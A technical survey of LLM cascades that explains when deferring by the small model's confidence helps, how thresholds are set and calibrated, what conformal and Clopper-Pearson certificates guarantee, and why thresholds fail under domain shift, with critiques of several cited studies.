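At a deferral rate of 25%, deferring by confidence does worse than deferring at random, even though confidence matches the small model's accuracy perfectly. This happens because the large model's accuracy drops by 55 points between groups 4 and 3, while the small model's drops by only 20. A better estimate of the small model's errors would therefore not help. If the large model were right 90% of the time in every group, the accuracy gaps would be 0, 30, 60 and 40 points, and both rules would defer group 3 first.

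### Specialists, noisy labels and shifted data

Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three situations in which the condition fails, and tested each with image classifiers.

Predicting the small model's error may not be enough when the large model is good at only some kinds of query. In one experiment, a small classifier trained on all of ImageNet deferred to a larger one trained on every dog image and a varying share of the other images. When the larger model was trained on all the other images, a rule that compared both models' confidence did little better than one that used the small model's confidence alone. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the comparison did clearly better, because the rule based on the small model's confidence sent the larger model many images that weren't dogs. The comparison requires running both models on every image, so it measures the value of knowing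 the larger model's confidence but isn't usable as a cascade.

Noisy labels are another problem. The researchers gave random training labels to every image in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small images. Neither model could learn those classes. The small model had low confidence on them, so the cascade used its deferrals on images where the larger model did no better. Questions with wrong or ambiguous reference answers could have the same effect on a language model cascade.

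In the experiment on distribution shift, both models trained on 500 images each of some classes and 50 each of the rest, but the test set contained all classes equally. The larger model was more accurate on the rare classes. A rule trained to predict the difference between the models deferred more images from those classes and did better than deferring by confidence.

The researchers deliberately created all three failures and report the results only in charts. On the unmodified datasets, confidence did about as well as the more complex rules. However, a language model cascade could easily run into the first failure, for example if its large model specialises in code or the operator has tuned the small model on company documents that the large model has never seen.

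### How often both models fail

Small and large models often fail on the same questions when the task is hard. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families on multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones 3 to 4 billion. They measured confidence as the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely options, which is closely related to normalised log-likelihood when the answer is a single letter.

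The table gives the range over the three pairs. The second column is the share of queries that both models would get wrong if their errors were unrelated, calculated by multiplying their error rates. The rescue and harm rates are also calculated from the published accuracies.

| Dataset | Both wrong if unrelated | Both wrong | Rescues | Harms | Mean AUROC for rescues | Gain over random deferral at 50% |
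|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX-Lite (exam questions) | 56–65% | 64–67% | 15–18% | 7–9% | 0.510 | -1.0 to 1.1 points |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 13–23% | 21–28% | 31–39% | 5–9% | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 points |
| SIB-200 (topic classification) | 4–7% | 11–12% | 13–35% | 3–5% | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 points |

On the exam questions, the small and large models often failed on the same questions mainly because both were weak. The large models got only 24% to 29% right. Shared failures were only slightly more common than they would be if the two models' errors were unrelated, whereas on topic classification they were about two to three times as common as that.

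Shared failures only partly explain why confidence was useless on the exam. Deferring half the questions with a perfect deferral rule would have raised accuracy to between 33% and 36%, compared with 20% to 25% using confidence. The small models were wrong on 63% to 86% of the questions in their most confident fifth, and the large models corrected only 16% to 22% of those errors. Some of the large models' corrections were probably lucky guesses, which no signal from the small models could predict.

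Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, found a similar pattern on 250 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Gemma 3 1B got 37.2% right and Gemma 3 12B got 48.4%. Both were wrong on 42.8% of the problems, only the larger model was right on 20% (rescues), and only the smaller model was right on 8.8% (harms). The larger model's accuracy is surprisingly low. The study limited answers to 256 tokens, so some of the shared failures may be solutions that were cut off.

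Their explanation is that deferral helps most on questions of medium difficulty, because both models solve the easy ones and fail on the hardest. Ranking queries from hardest to easiest therefore starts with questions that neither model can solve. They measured difficulty by the number of calculation steps in the reference solution. Step count predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.649, but its AUROC for rescues was only 0.522, close to chance.

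Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, whereas picking wrong options at random would give 33% and 13%. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models. A large model from a different developer may therefore share somewhat fewer errors with the small one, but as both models improve, their remaining errors may overlap more.

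Tan and colleagues found much less overlap between Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B, but they counted only identical errors that the larger model also made every time, and their questions were not multiple-choice. The larger model could have given a different wrong answer on many of the other questions, which is no better for a cascade than the same wrong answer.

### How the score tracks the large model's errors

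A formula in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) shows how shared errors reduce the benefit of a good score. If D is 1 for deferred queries and 0 for the rest, the cascade's accuracy minus that of random deferral at the same rate is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D, \text{small model wrong}) - \mathrm{Cov}(D, \text{large model wrong})$$

Each covariance is the share of all queries that are deferred and that the given model answers wrongly, minus the share expected under random deferral. In the four-group example, deferring group 3 adds 6.9 points because it defers more of the small model's errors than random deferral would. But it loses 10.9 points because the large model also fails on more of these queries than it would on a random selection, which leaves the cascade 4.1 points below random deferral.

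Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, averaged this difference over all deferral rates and expressed it in terms of AUROC. For a two-model cascade, the average gain over random deferral is

$$a_S(1-a_S)\left(A_S - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_L(1-a_L)\left(A_L - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where a_S and a_L are the two models' accuracies. A_S is the AUROC of the small model's score for its own right answers, and A_L is the AUROC of the same score for the large model's right answers. In the four-group example, A_S is 0.74, which looks useful, but A_L is 0.85. The average gain is only 0.16 points, compared with 4.2 for the optimal rule.

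Bouchard measured both AUROCs using the geometric-mean form of the score. The study chose the best pair from eight models for each of 500 budgets, and the table shows averages over those choices.

| Dataset | AUROC for small model | AUROC for large model | Average gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.786 | 0.665 | 2.4 points |
| TriviaQA | 0.747 | 0.637 | 2.8 points |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.645 | 0.635 | 0.3 points |
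| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.709 | 0.591 | 0.8 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.756 | 0.666 | 1.7 points |

The score predicted the large model's errors better than chance on all five datasets, although it uses nothing from the large model. It must therefore partly reflect how hard a question is for models in general. On MATH, it predicted the two models' errors almost equally well, and its advantage over random deferral nearly disappeared.

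The models' accuracies also matter. On SimpleQA, the cheapest model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 4.4% of questions correctly, and the best, GPT-4o, answered 38.2%. These accuracies give the small model's AUROC a weight of 0.04 in the formula and the large model's a weight of 0.24. For this pair, the score beats random deferral only if A_S − 0.5 is more than five times A_L − 0.5. So when the small model is very weak, a score that detects its errors fairly well can still do no better than random deferral.

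Bouchard also simulated confidence scores that were all equally good by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting the small model's errors. On MATH, a score that depended only on whether the small model was right gained 2.9 points over random deferral. A score that mostly reflected how many other models failed on the question did 0.7 points worse than random deferral.

Taking the large model's errors into account can also narrow the gap between the score and signals that need more compute. In the GSM8K test by Pishehvar and colleagues, semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers disagree in meaning, predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.647 for the score. But it also predicted the large model's errors, with an AUROC of 0.639, while the score was at chance (0.490). Bouchard's formula turns these figures into average gains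 of about 5.2 points for semantic entropy and 3.7 for the score, a much smaller difference than the AUROCs for the small model's errors suggest. Both estimates are rough because the test had only 250 problems.

### Rules trained to predict the gap

The optimal rule needs the large model's chance of being right, but running the large model to find out would defeat the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the gap from the small model's output. This requires labelled queries that both models have already answered. They tried three targets:

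- the difference in correctness, which is 1 for a rescue, -1 for a harm and 0 otherwise
- the difference between the probabilities that the two models gave to the right answer
- the large model's highest probability, from which the rule then subtracts the small model's.

These rules beat confidence in all three of the paper's failure cases. But if the small model's output barely helps predict when the large model fails, the best available prediction of the large model's accuracy is a constant, and the rule ranks queries just as confidence does. The network can also overfit, as it did in one version of the dog experiment despite having hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units.

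Bouchard tested the first target on language models, using between 527 and 999 labelled queries per dataset. Two rules used five measures based on token probabilities, and two used embeddings of the question and the answer. In each pair, one rule predicted whether the small model was correct and the other predicted the gap. The table shows how many points of accuracy each cascade gained over the best single model within the same budget.

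| Dataset | Score, untrained | Token measures, own correctness | Token measures, gap | Embeddings, own correctness | Embeddings, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.88 | 3.90 | 3.89 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 6.00 | 6.61 | 6.62 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.44 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 7.73 | 7.45 | 7.79 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.60 | 5.98 | 6.48 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Predicting the gap was better than predicting the small model's correctness in eight of the ten comparisons, and the difference was at most 0.03 points in the other two. The benefit was much larger with embeddings, perhaps because they contain information about the topic that token probabilities lack. The gains over the untrained score were small, however. The gap rule based on token measures was at most 0.6 points better than that score and was slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. The embedding-based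 rule was up to 1.2 points better on three datasets but 1.6 points worse on MMLU.

Gupta and colleagues' learned rule, which predicts rescues from quantiles of the token probabilities, is of the same type. *Signed Rescue Routing* trains separate predictors for rescues and harms. It reports better results than a rule that predicts errors, but its figures are inconsistent. At a deferral rate of 50%, it counts 55% of deferred queries as rescues. That would be 27.5% of all queries, but only 12.4% of the test queries were rescues. The argument for subtracting harms is sound, but these results are not good evidence of how much doing so helps.

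### Estimating the large model's confidence without running it

Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, used a separate model to estimate the large model's confidence. They built a cascade from two older models, Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B. They ran the large model once on a set of training questions and sorted its answers into ten bands by entropy. They then trained an 86-million-parameter model to read a question and predict the large model's accuracy in the band containing its answer to that question.

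A second classifier learned to predict rescues from this prediction and the probabilities that the small model gave to each answer option at several of its internal layers. The table shows the area under the deferral curve for four methods. "Small model only" uses these probabilities without the prediction about the large model.

| Dataset | Random deferral | Highest probability | Small model only | Both directions |
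|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.784 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.825 | 0.871 | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.677 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.722 |
| MMLU | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.544 | 0.554 |
| CSQA | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.519 | 0.517 |

Adding the prediction about the large model helped on three datasets and slightly hurt on two. It helped most on MMLU, where the AUROC for predicting whether the large model would be right was 0.72. On the other datasets, this AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58, so the question alone was of little use for predicting whether the large model would be right. Replacing the prediction with the large model's actual confidence would have raised the area on MMLU only from 0.554 to 0.559.

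The paper's highest estimated cost saving, 42.5% compared with deferring by the highest probability, comes from BoolQ. The predictor of the large model's confidence was no better than chance on that dataset, and the cascade did better without it, so the saving probably comes from the internal layers.

### When the large model is almost always right

Predicting the small model's error is close to optimal if the large model rarely fails. Bouchard's formula gives an upper limit on the loss from the large model's errors. If the large model is right on 98% of queries, the second term is at most 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.5, or about 1 percentage point. At the 78.75% accuracy of the four-group example, it can reach 8.4 points.

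A weaker large model would do just as well if it were equally likely to be right on every query, but models fail more often on hard questions, so a large model's accuracy is nearly uniform only when it is close to 100%. Accuracy that high is plausible for routine queries, but much less so for competition mathematics or obscure facts.

Confidence can also work when the large model is far from perfect, provided it still does much better on the queries where the small model is unsure. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested this on grading students' work. It measured agreement with human graders by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The small GPT model had a kappa of 0.87 on the cases it kept and 0.50 on those it deferred. On the deferred cases, the large models raised kappa by between 0.17 (GPT) and 0.26 (Gemini).

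An operator can find out which situation applies by running both models on a few hundred labelled queries and counting rescues, harms and shared failures. If the score's AUROC for rescues is close to its AUROC for the small model's errors, as on GSM8K (0.648 and 0.647), there is little reason to train a more complicated rule. If the AUROC for rescues is much lower, a better detector of the small model's errors may add little, and it is more useful to train a rule that predicts the gap on the labelled queries.

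## How is the threshold set, and what can be guaranteed?

An operator sets the threshold by running both models on labelled validation queries, sorting the queries by score and choosing the cut-off that fits a budget or an accuracy target. Turning the scores into probabilities lets the operator state an error rate and weigh errors against cost, but it doesn't improve the deferral curve, because the order of the queries stays the same. Statistical methods can guarantee a limit on the small model's errors, but they need many labelled answers, and in published tests few small models met strict limits.

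### From validation queries to a threshold

The operator first collects queries like those the cascade will receive, with reference answers, and runs both models on all of them. For each query, the operator records the score, the cost of each run and whether each model was right. The operator then sorts the queries from lowest to highest score. Any threshold divides this list into deferred and kept queries.

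If the operator has a budget of B per query, the cost formula for a cascade gives the deferral rate it can afford:

$$D = \frac{B - c_S}{c_L}$$

The threshold is then the D quantile of the scores. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one and the budget is 40% of the large model's cost, D is 30%. With 1,000 validation queries, the threshold lies between the 300th and 301st lowest scores, and the long-run deferral rate will usually be within 3 percentage points of the target. Setting the threshold this way requires only the scores, not labels or outputs from the large model.

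An accuracy target requires the labels and the large model's answers. For n validation queries and a threshold t, the cascade's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}(t) = \frac{(\text{kept queries the small model got right}) + (\text{deferred queries the large model got right})}{n}$$

The operator calculates this for every possible threshold and picks the one that reaches the target with the fewest deferrals. In the six-query example, a target of 65% means deferring A and B, and a target of 80% means deferring A to D, with a threshold between -0.16 and -0.11. The operator needs to check every threshold because harms can make accuracy fall as the deferral rate rises.

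### Testing on fresh queries

A threshold tends to look better on the validation queries than on new ones, because the operator picked it for its results on the validation queries. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, measured how often such a threshold misses its target. They sent 1,000 requests in each of 51 languages to three commercial systems that return a probability for each option of a fixed question. On a random half of the requests, they set a threshold for each language so that at most 5% of the accepted answers were wrong. They then applied each threshold to the other half. They did this for 200 random splits.

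The average error rate on the second half was 5.1% to 5.2%, close to the 5% target. But the error rate exceeded the target in 49% to 53% of cases, depending on the system. A threshold that just meets a limit on one sample has about an even chance of exceeding it on another.

The operator therefore needs a safety margin and a separate set of labelled queries for a final test. If the operator adjusts the threshold after seeing the test result, those queries have become validation queries and no longer give a fair estimate.

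### Three calibration maps

A calibration map turns the score into an estimated chance that the answer is right. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compares three common maps. Two of them have simple formulas for a confidence c between 0 and 1, such as the geometric mean token probability:

$$\text{temperature scaling: } \hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right) \qquad \text{Platt scaling: } \hat{c} = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\big)$$

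Here logit(c) is the logarithm of the odds c/(1 - c), and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A confidence of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. Temperature scaling with T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75. Platt scaling can also multiply the odds by a constant. With a = 0.5 and b = -ln 3, it takes the square root of the odds and divides the result by 3, giving even odds, or a confidence of 0.5.

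Temperature scaling cannot lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so it fails on a small model that is always confident but usually wrong. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the ARC-Challenge science questions right and had a calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced this error to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

Isotonic regression, the third map, fits a step function that never decreases. In the six-query example, the small model's results on A to F, in order of rising score, are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, right. C and D are out of order, so isotonic regression pools them and gives both a confidence of 0.5. A and B get 0, and E and F get 1. As these extreme values show, the method can overfit when there are few labelled queries, but it can also fit shapes that a formula with one or two parameters cannot.

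### Why calibration can't improve the deferral curve

Let g be a strictly increasing map, which always gives a higher output for a higher score. Then for any threshold t,

$$s(x) < t \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g(s(x)) < g(t)$$

The calibrated score with threshold g(t) therefore defers the same queries as the raw score with threshold t, so the deferral curve and the AUROC don't change. Cubing the confidences in the six-query example was one such map. Temperature scaling is another. Platt scaling is also one if a is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's combinations of model and dataset.

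Shen proves this result for selective prediction, and Rabanser and Papernot make the same argument in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) adds that recalibration can't recover information about the query that the score has lost.

Isotonic regression can make the curve slightly worse because it creates ties. In the six-query example, C and D now have the same confidence, so no threshold can defer A, B and C while keeping D. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced about 20 distinct confidence levels to 5 on average.

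Temperature scaling can change how queries rank by confidence if the operator applies it inside the softmax, where it affects every possible token. Suppose one query has two answers, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. Another query's best answer has a probability of 0.62, and the remaining 0.38 is spread evenly over 38 other answers. With T = 2, the best answer's probability falls to 0.55 for the first query and to 0.17 for the second, which reverses their order. Rabanser and Papernot note that such reordering can improve the ranking a little, but that larger gains require a signal with new information about the query.

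### What calibration is still useful for

Calibrated confidences let an operator estimate the error rate of the kept answers without labelling them. If their average calibrated confidence is 0.93, about 7% should be wrong, as long as the queries resemble those used to fit the calibration map.

Calibration also lets the operator weigh errors against the price of calls to the large model. Suppose a wrong answer costs $2 and a call costs $0.10, or 5% as much. If the large model is right on 95% of queries, the optimal rule is to defer when the small model's chance of being right is below 90%. If the price of a call doubles, the cut-off falls to 85%, and the operator can change it without labelling new queries.

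A separate calibration map for each group of queries can improve the overall deferral curve. For example, a geometric mean of 0.85 might correspond to 90% accuracy on trivia but only 60% on mathematics. A single threshold on the raw score would defer both answers or neither, whereas separate maps would defer the mathematics questions first. Each map needs its own labelled data. In Shen's tests, the average calibration error was 0.157 with one temperature shared across all models and datasets, 0.155 with one per dataset, and 0.072 with one for each combination of model and dataset.

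Groups can still differ in how often the system defers their requests. In tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of English requests but only 27% of Javanese ones with a single threshold of 0.9. Even when each language had its own threshold for a 5% error rate, the three systems' acceptance rates were 17 to 19 percentage points higher for English than for the average other language.

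### How much did UCCI save?

UCCI is a cascade that puts calibration at the centre of its design. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, tested it on 75,000 search queries from a photo management system. The models had to extract details such as the camera, lens and aperture from each query. The small model had 4 billion parameters and the large one 12 billion. As its signal, UCCI uses the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the answer:

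$$u(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_{i,1} - p_{i,2}\right)$$

Kotte fitted an isotonic map on 22,500 queries, used another 15,000 to find the lowest-cost threshold that met an accuracy target, and tested the cascade on the remaining 37,500. The small model had an F1 of 0.847 and the large one 0.932. Kotte reports that, at an F1 of 0.91, the cascade cost 2.08 times as much as the small model. The large model alone cost 3.02 times as much as the small one, so the cascade saved 31% relative to the large model.

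Calibration error fell from 0.12 to 0.03, but Kotte reports both figures for the calibration set, which was also used to fit the map. On that data, isotonic regression makes the average prediction on each step of the map equal to the observed error rate, so the calibration error should be zero if the answers are grouped by their calibrated values. The published 0.03 must come from different data or a different grouping, and Kotte doesn't explain which.

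The cost saving has a more serious problem. Kotte's formula charges a kept query for the small model and a deferred query only for the large one. But UCCI can't calculate the margin until the small model has written its answer, so every deferred query needs both models. The published cost implies the deferral rate:

$$2.08 = (1 - D) + 3.02\,D, \qquad \text{so } D = 53.5\%$$

Kotte's results for two other cost ratios imply the same rate. The appendix gives average times of 47.2 milliseconds for the small model and 142.3 for the large one, each measured separately, so the large model's time excludes the small model's run. The total is therefore 1 + 0.535 × 3.02 = 2.61 times the small model's time, about 13% less than running the large model alone. The table applies the same correction to the methods that Kotte compared at an F1 of 0.91.

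| Method | Published cost | Implied deferral rate | Cost with both models | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCCI, calibrated margin | 2.08 | 53% | 2.61 | 13% |
| Conformal method, raw margin | 2.18 | 58% | 2.76 | 8% |
| Threshold in the style of FrugalGPT | 2.24 | 61% | 2.85 | 6% |
| Token entropy | 2.31 | 65% | 2.96 | 2% |

Even random routing might have been cheaper than UCCI. Sending a random 74% of queries straight to the large model and the rest to the small one would also reach an F1 of about 0.91, and it would cost about 2.50 because no query would run on both models. This estimate is rough, because F1 is not a simple average over queries and the target is rounded. UCCI's margin does identify useful queries to defer, since UCCI reaches that F1 by deferring 53% of queries rather than 74%. But the small model costs a third as much as the large one, and running it on every query cancels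 the saving. By the same calculation, UCCI would be cheaper than random routing if the large model cost more than about 3.6 times as much as the small one.

The results don't support Kotte's conclusion that calibration is the part of the system worth engineering. Switching from entropy to the raw margin lowers the published cost by 0.13, which could come from a better signal. Calibrating the margin appears to lower the cost by another 0.10, but isotonic regression doesn't reorder queries, so a better order can't be the reason. Rounding could be, because the cascade's F1 would differ by only about 0.004 between the two methods, given a gap of 5 percentage points in their deferral rates and 0.085 in the models' F1.

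The comparison also contains a contradiction. It lists UCCI's F1 as 0.01 above the target at a cost of 2.00, but gives 2.08 as the cost of reaching the target.

### Certifying an error rate

Suppose an operator wants to guarantee that at most 5% of the kept answers are wrong. If the true error rate were above 5%, the chance of finding no errors in n kept answers would be less than 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. An operator who checks 59 kept answers and finds no errors can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 5%.

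A single error raises the required number of checked answers to 93, and five errors raise it to 208. With five errors, only 2.4% of the checked answers are wrong, so the safety margin is still large. The Clopper-Pearson bound generalises this calculation to any number of errors.

The calculation assumes that the operator chose the threshold beforehand. If the operator tries twenty thresholds and uses one that passes, there is a greater chance that a bad threshold passes by luck. The usual correction divides the permitted 5% risk of a false certificate by twenty, so each threshold has to pass at 0.25%. This raises the minimum from 59 error-free answers to 117.

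*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) avoids this correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to most lenient, and stopping at the first failure. This method can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time if each test has a 5% risk of passing a bad threshold. But the strictest threshold must keep enough answers to pass its own test, or the search ends without certifying any threshold.

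Shen applied the Clopper-Pearson bound, with the correction for several thresholds, to eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The signal was a confidence from 0 to 100 that each model stated with its answer, rather than the normalised log-likelihood. This stated confidence was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. Shen used 200 calibration questions from ARC-Challenge and 200 from TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions.

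Only three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset passed at a limit of 20% errors:

| Model and dataset | Answers kept | Error rate on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No model passed the 10% limit, even though Qwen2.5-14B got only about 8% of the ARC-Challenge test questions wrong. The small calibration sets explain much of this. With 200 kept answers and twenty candidate thresholds, a model passes the 20% limit only if it makes at most 24 errors (12%), and the 10% limit only if it makes at most 8 (4%). A model with a true error rate of 8% would need roughly 2,000 labelled questions to have an even chance of passing at 10%.

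Some limits are out of reach without heavy deferral, however many labels the operator has. Let μ be the small model's error rate on all queries and α the limit for kept answers. A perfect score would defer only wrong answers. After deferring a share D of all queries, the error rate among the rest would be (μ - D)/(1 - D), so meeting the limit requires

$$D \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

Kotte shows that any method must defer a minimum share of queries to reach a given error rate. If the small model is wrong on 36% of queries, it must defer at least 29% of all queries to get the error rate on the rest down to 10%, and more than that with a real confidence score.

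Kotte also tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence measure and limit, with limits from 5% to 20%. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and one of the measures was the geometric mean token probability. Between 51 and 80 combinations passed, depending on the statistical test. At a limit of 10%, nearly all the passes came from extracting fields into a structured format, where the average error was 3%.

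These counts partly reflect how the search began. Kotte's first candidate was the strictest threshold that kept at least 20 answers. None of the three tests can pass at these limits with 20 answers, even if all 20 are right, so a combination could pass only if many answers shared the highest scores. An operator can avoid this by starting with a threshold that keeps a few hundred answers.

A threshold can sometimes be set without human labels. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) certifies how often a compressed model disagrees with its full-precision version, and sends every query to the full version if no threshold passes. But the certificate covers only agreement between the two models, which can both be wrong.

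### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control often limits a different quantity: the share of all queries on which the small model's answer is both kept and wrong. If the small model keeps 10 of 100 answers and gets two of them wrong, its error rate among kept answers is 20%, but this share is only 2%. For m such errors among n calibration queries, the method picks the most lenient threshold that satisfies

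$$\frac{m + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next query also being an error. Lowering the threshold can only add errors of this kind, so the operator can search all thresholds without a correction. With 200 calibration queries and a limit of 5%, the small model can make up to 9 errors. If it kept only 100 of the 200 answers and made all 9 errors, 9% of the kept answers would be wrong.

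The guarantee is also weaker because it holds only on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so a particular threshold can exceed the limit. The Clopper-Pearson bound limits how often this happens.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, tested a version of this method on a cascade of three models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters. They measured confidence by the geometric mean token probability on the MMLU exam and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. They divided the overall limit among the three models and checked each one on separate data.

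The lowest limits that passed were 35% on MMLU and 40% on HellaSwag. These limits are too loose to be useful, since the smallest model alone was wrong on only 25% of the MMLU test questions. At a limit of 45%, where Sun and colleagues compared the methods in detail, the 9-billion-parameter model alone was cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade on both datasets. On MMLU, it got 85% right, compared with 83% for the cascade.

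The MMLU results also cast doubt on the guarantee's assumption that calibration and test queries come from the same source. At the 45% limit, the checks on the calibration data add up to about 40% of queries with an accepted wrong answer, compared with only 17% on the test data. With about 300 queries in each set, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test questions were probably easier. Here the difference made the cascade look safer, but it could equally have made it look less safe.

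### Prediction sets and invalid guarantees

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses another conformal method, which decides whether to defer by counting plausible answers. For each query, it builds a prediction set of every answer option whose confidence is above a cut-off. It sets the cut-off on calibration queries so that the set contains the right answer at least 1 - α of the time. The cascade keeps the small model's answer only if the set contains a single option. With a cut-off of 0.1, it would keep an answer with a probability of 0.95 but defer if two options had probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2.

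With two models, the method guarantees that at most a fraction 2α of all queries end with an accepted wrong answer. Dou and colleagues estimated confidence from 16 sampled answers per query, but token probabilities also work. The method requires a fixed list of possible answers.

Their cost formula charges for the small model on every query, which avoids UCCI's problem. The large model cost 2.7 times as much as the small one, so the cascade saves money only if it keeps more than 37% of the small model's answers. With Llama models and α = 0.1, it kept 86% on ARC-Challenge, which halved the cost. On MMLU it kept 31% and cost slightly more than the large model alone, and on the harder MMLU-Pro it kept none.

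Some published guarantees are invalid. In *LEC*, Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) aim to limit the error rate among kept answers, on average over calibration samples. With a 5% limit, their rule can accept a threshold after only 20 kept answers without an error, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound requires 59.

A simple case contradicts their theorem. Suppose the score is pure noise and the small model is wrong on 6% of queries. In 29% of calibration samples (0.94²⁰), the 20 highest-scoring answers contain no errors, and the rule sets a threshold. Because the score is noise, 6% of the answers the rule keeps are wrong regardless of the sample, so the average error rate exceeds the 5% limit.

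*RouteNLP* (2026) sets its thresholds on 500 examples per task and model. It measures uncertainty as the average of 1 minus each token's probability, and sets the threshold at roughly the 95th percentile of uncertainty among correct answers. The system therefore keeps about 95% of the small model's correct answers. The paper claims that the system will also keep wrong answers on at most 5% of queries, but this doesn't follow. If the small model is wrong on 40% of queries and is no more uncertain on those, the system also keeps about 95% of the wrong answers, or 38% of all queries. The paper does recommend treating the thresholds as a starting point and monitoring the system in use.

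### What the guarantees assume

Even a valid certificate depends on the labels being right. If a judge model marks some wrong answers as right, the certified error rate will be too low, and labelling more queries won't correct it.

The guarantees are also averages over all queries, so a cascade with a certified error rate of 5% could be wrong on 2% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. An operator who needs a limit for each group has to certify each group separately, using at least 59 kept answers from each.

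Finally, the calibration queries must come from the same source as future queries, and the model, prompt and decoding method must stay the same. If any of these changes, or users start asking a new kind of question, the operator has to label new queries and certify the threshold again.

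## Does a threshold hold for other kinds of query?

A threshold chosen for one kind of query usually does not hold for another. The score may still rank right answers above wrong ones on new data, but at a fixed threshold, the error rate among the small model's accepted answers changes with query difficulty, answer type and prompt. Compressing or retraining the small model can change it too. An operator therefore needs labelled examples of each main kind of query, and has to keep checking a sample of accepted answers once the cascade is in use.

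### Ranking can carry over when the error rate doesn't

Suppose a threshold keeps 80% of the small model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. On queries where the model is right 80% of the time, the cascade keeps 72% of the answers, and 11% of those are wrong. On harder queries, where the model is right 40% of the time, the same threshold keeps 56% of the answers, and 43% of those are wrong. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it compares right answers with wrong ones, however many there are of each.

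Bayes' rule gives the general relation. If a is the small model's accuracy on a kind of query, the odds that an answer with score s is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid s)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid s)} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{P(s \mid \text{right})}{P(s \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The last factor determines the ranking. If that factor stays the same while accuracy falls, each score corresponds to a lower chance that the answer is right. Nguyen's results on TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro show that the score can rank answers on both datasets, but not that one threshold would work for both.

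Kamath, Jia and Liang measured this effect in BERT, a language model from 2018, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained it on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on five other datasets. It got 81% of the SQuAD questions right but only 18% to 48% on the others. Answers to which it gave a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. The lower accuracy is enough to explain this drop, since putting the other datasets' average accuracy of 39% into the formula turns 80% into about 37%.

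Mixing the two kinds of question also made the ranking worse. When all the test questions came from one source, the model's own probability did about as well as a classifier trained to predict its errors. On an equal mixture, ranking by probability let the model answer only 48% of questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 56% using the classifier and 75% with a perfect ranking. A SQuAD answer and a new answer with the same probability had very different chances of being right, so a single ranking put many of them in the wrong order. The classifier could partly tell the sources apart by the length of the passage, and without that input its figure fell to 52%.

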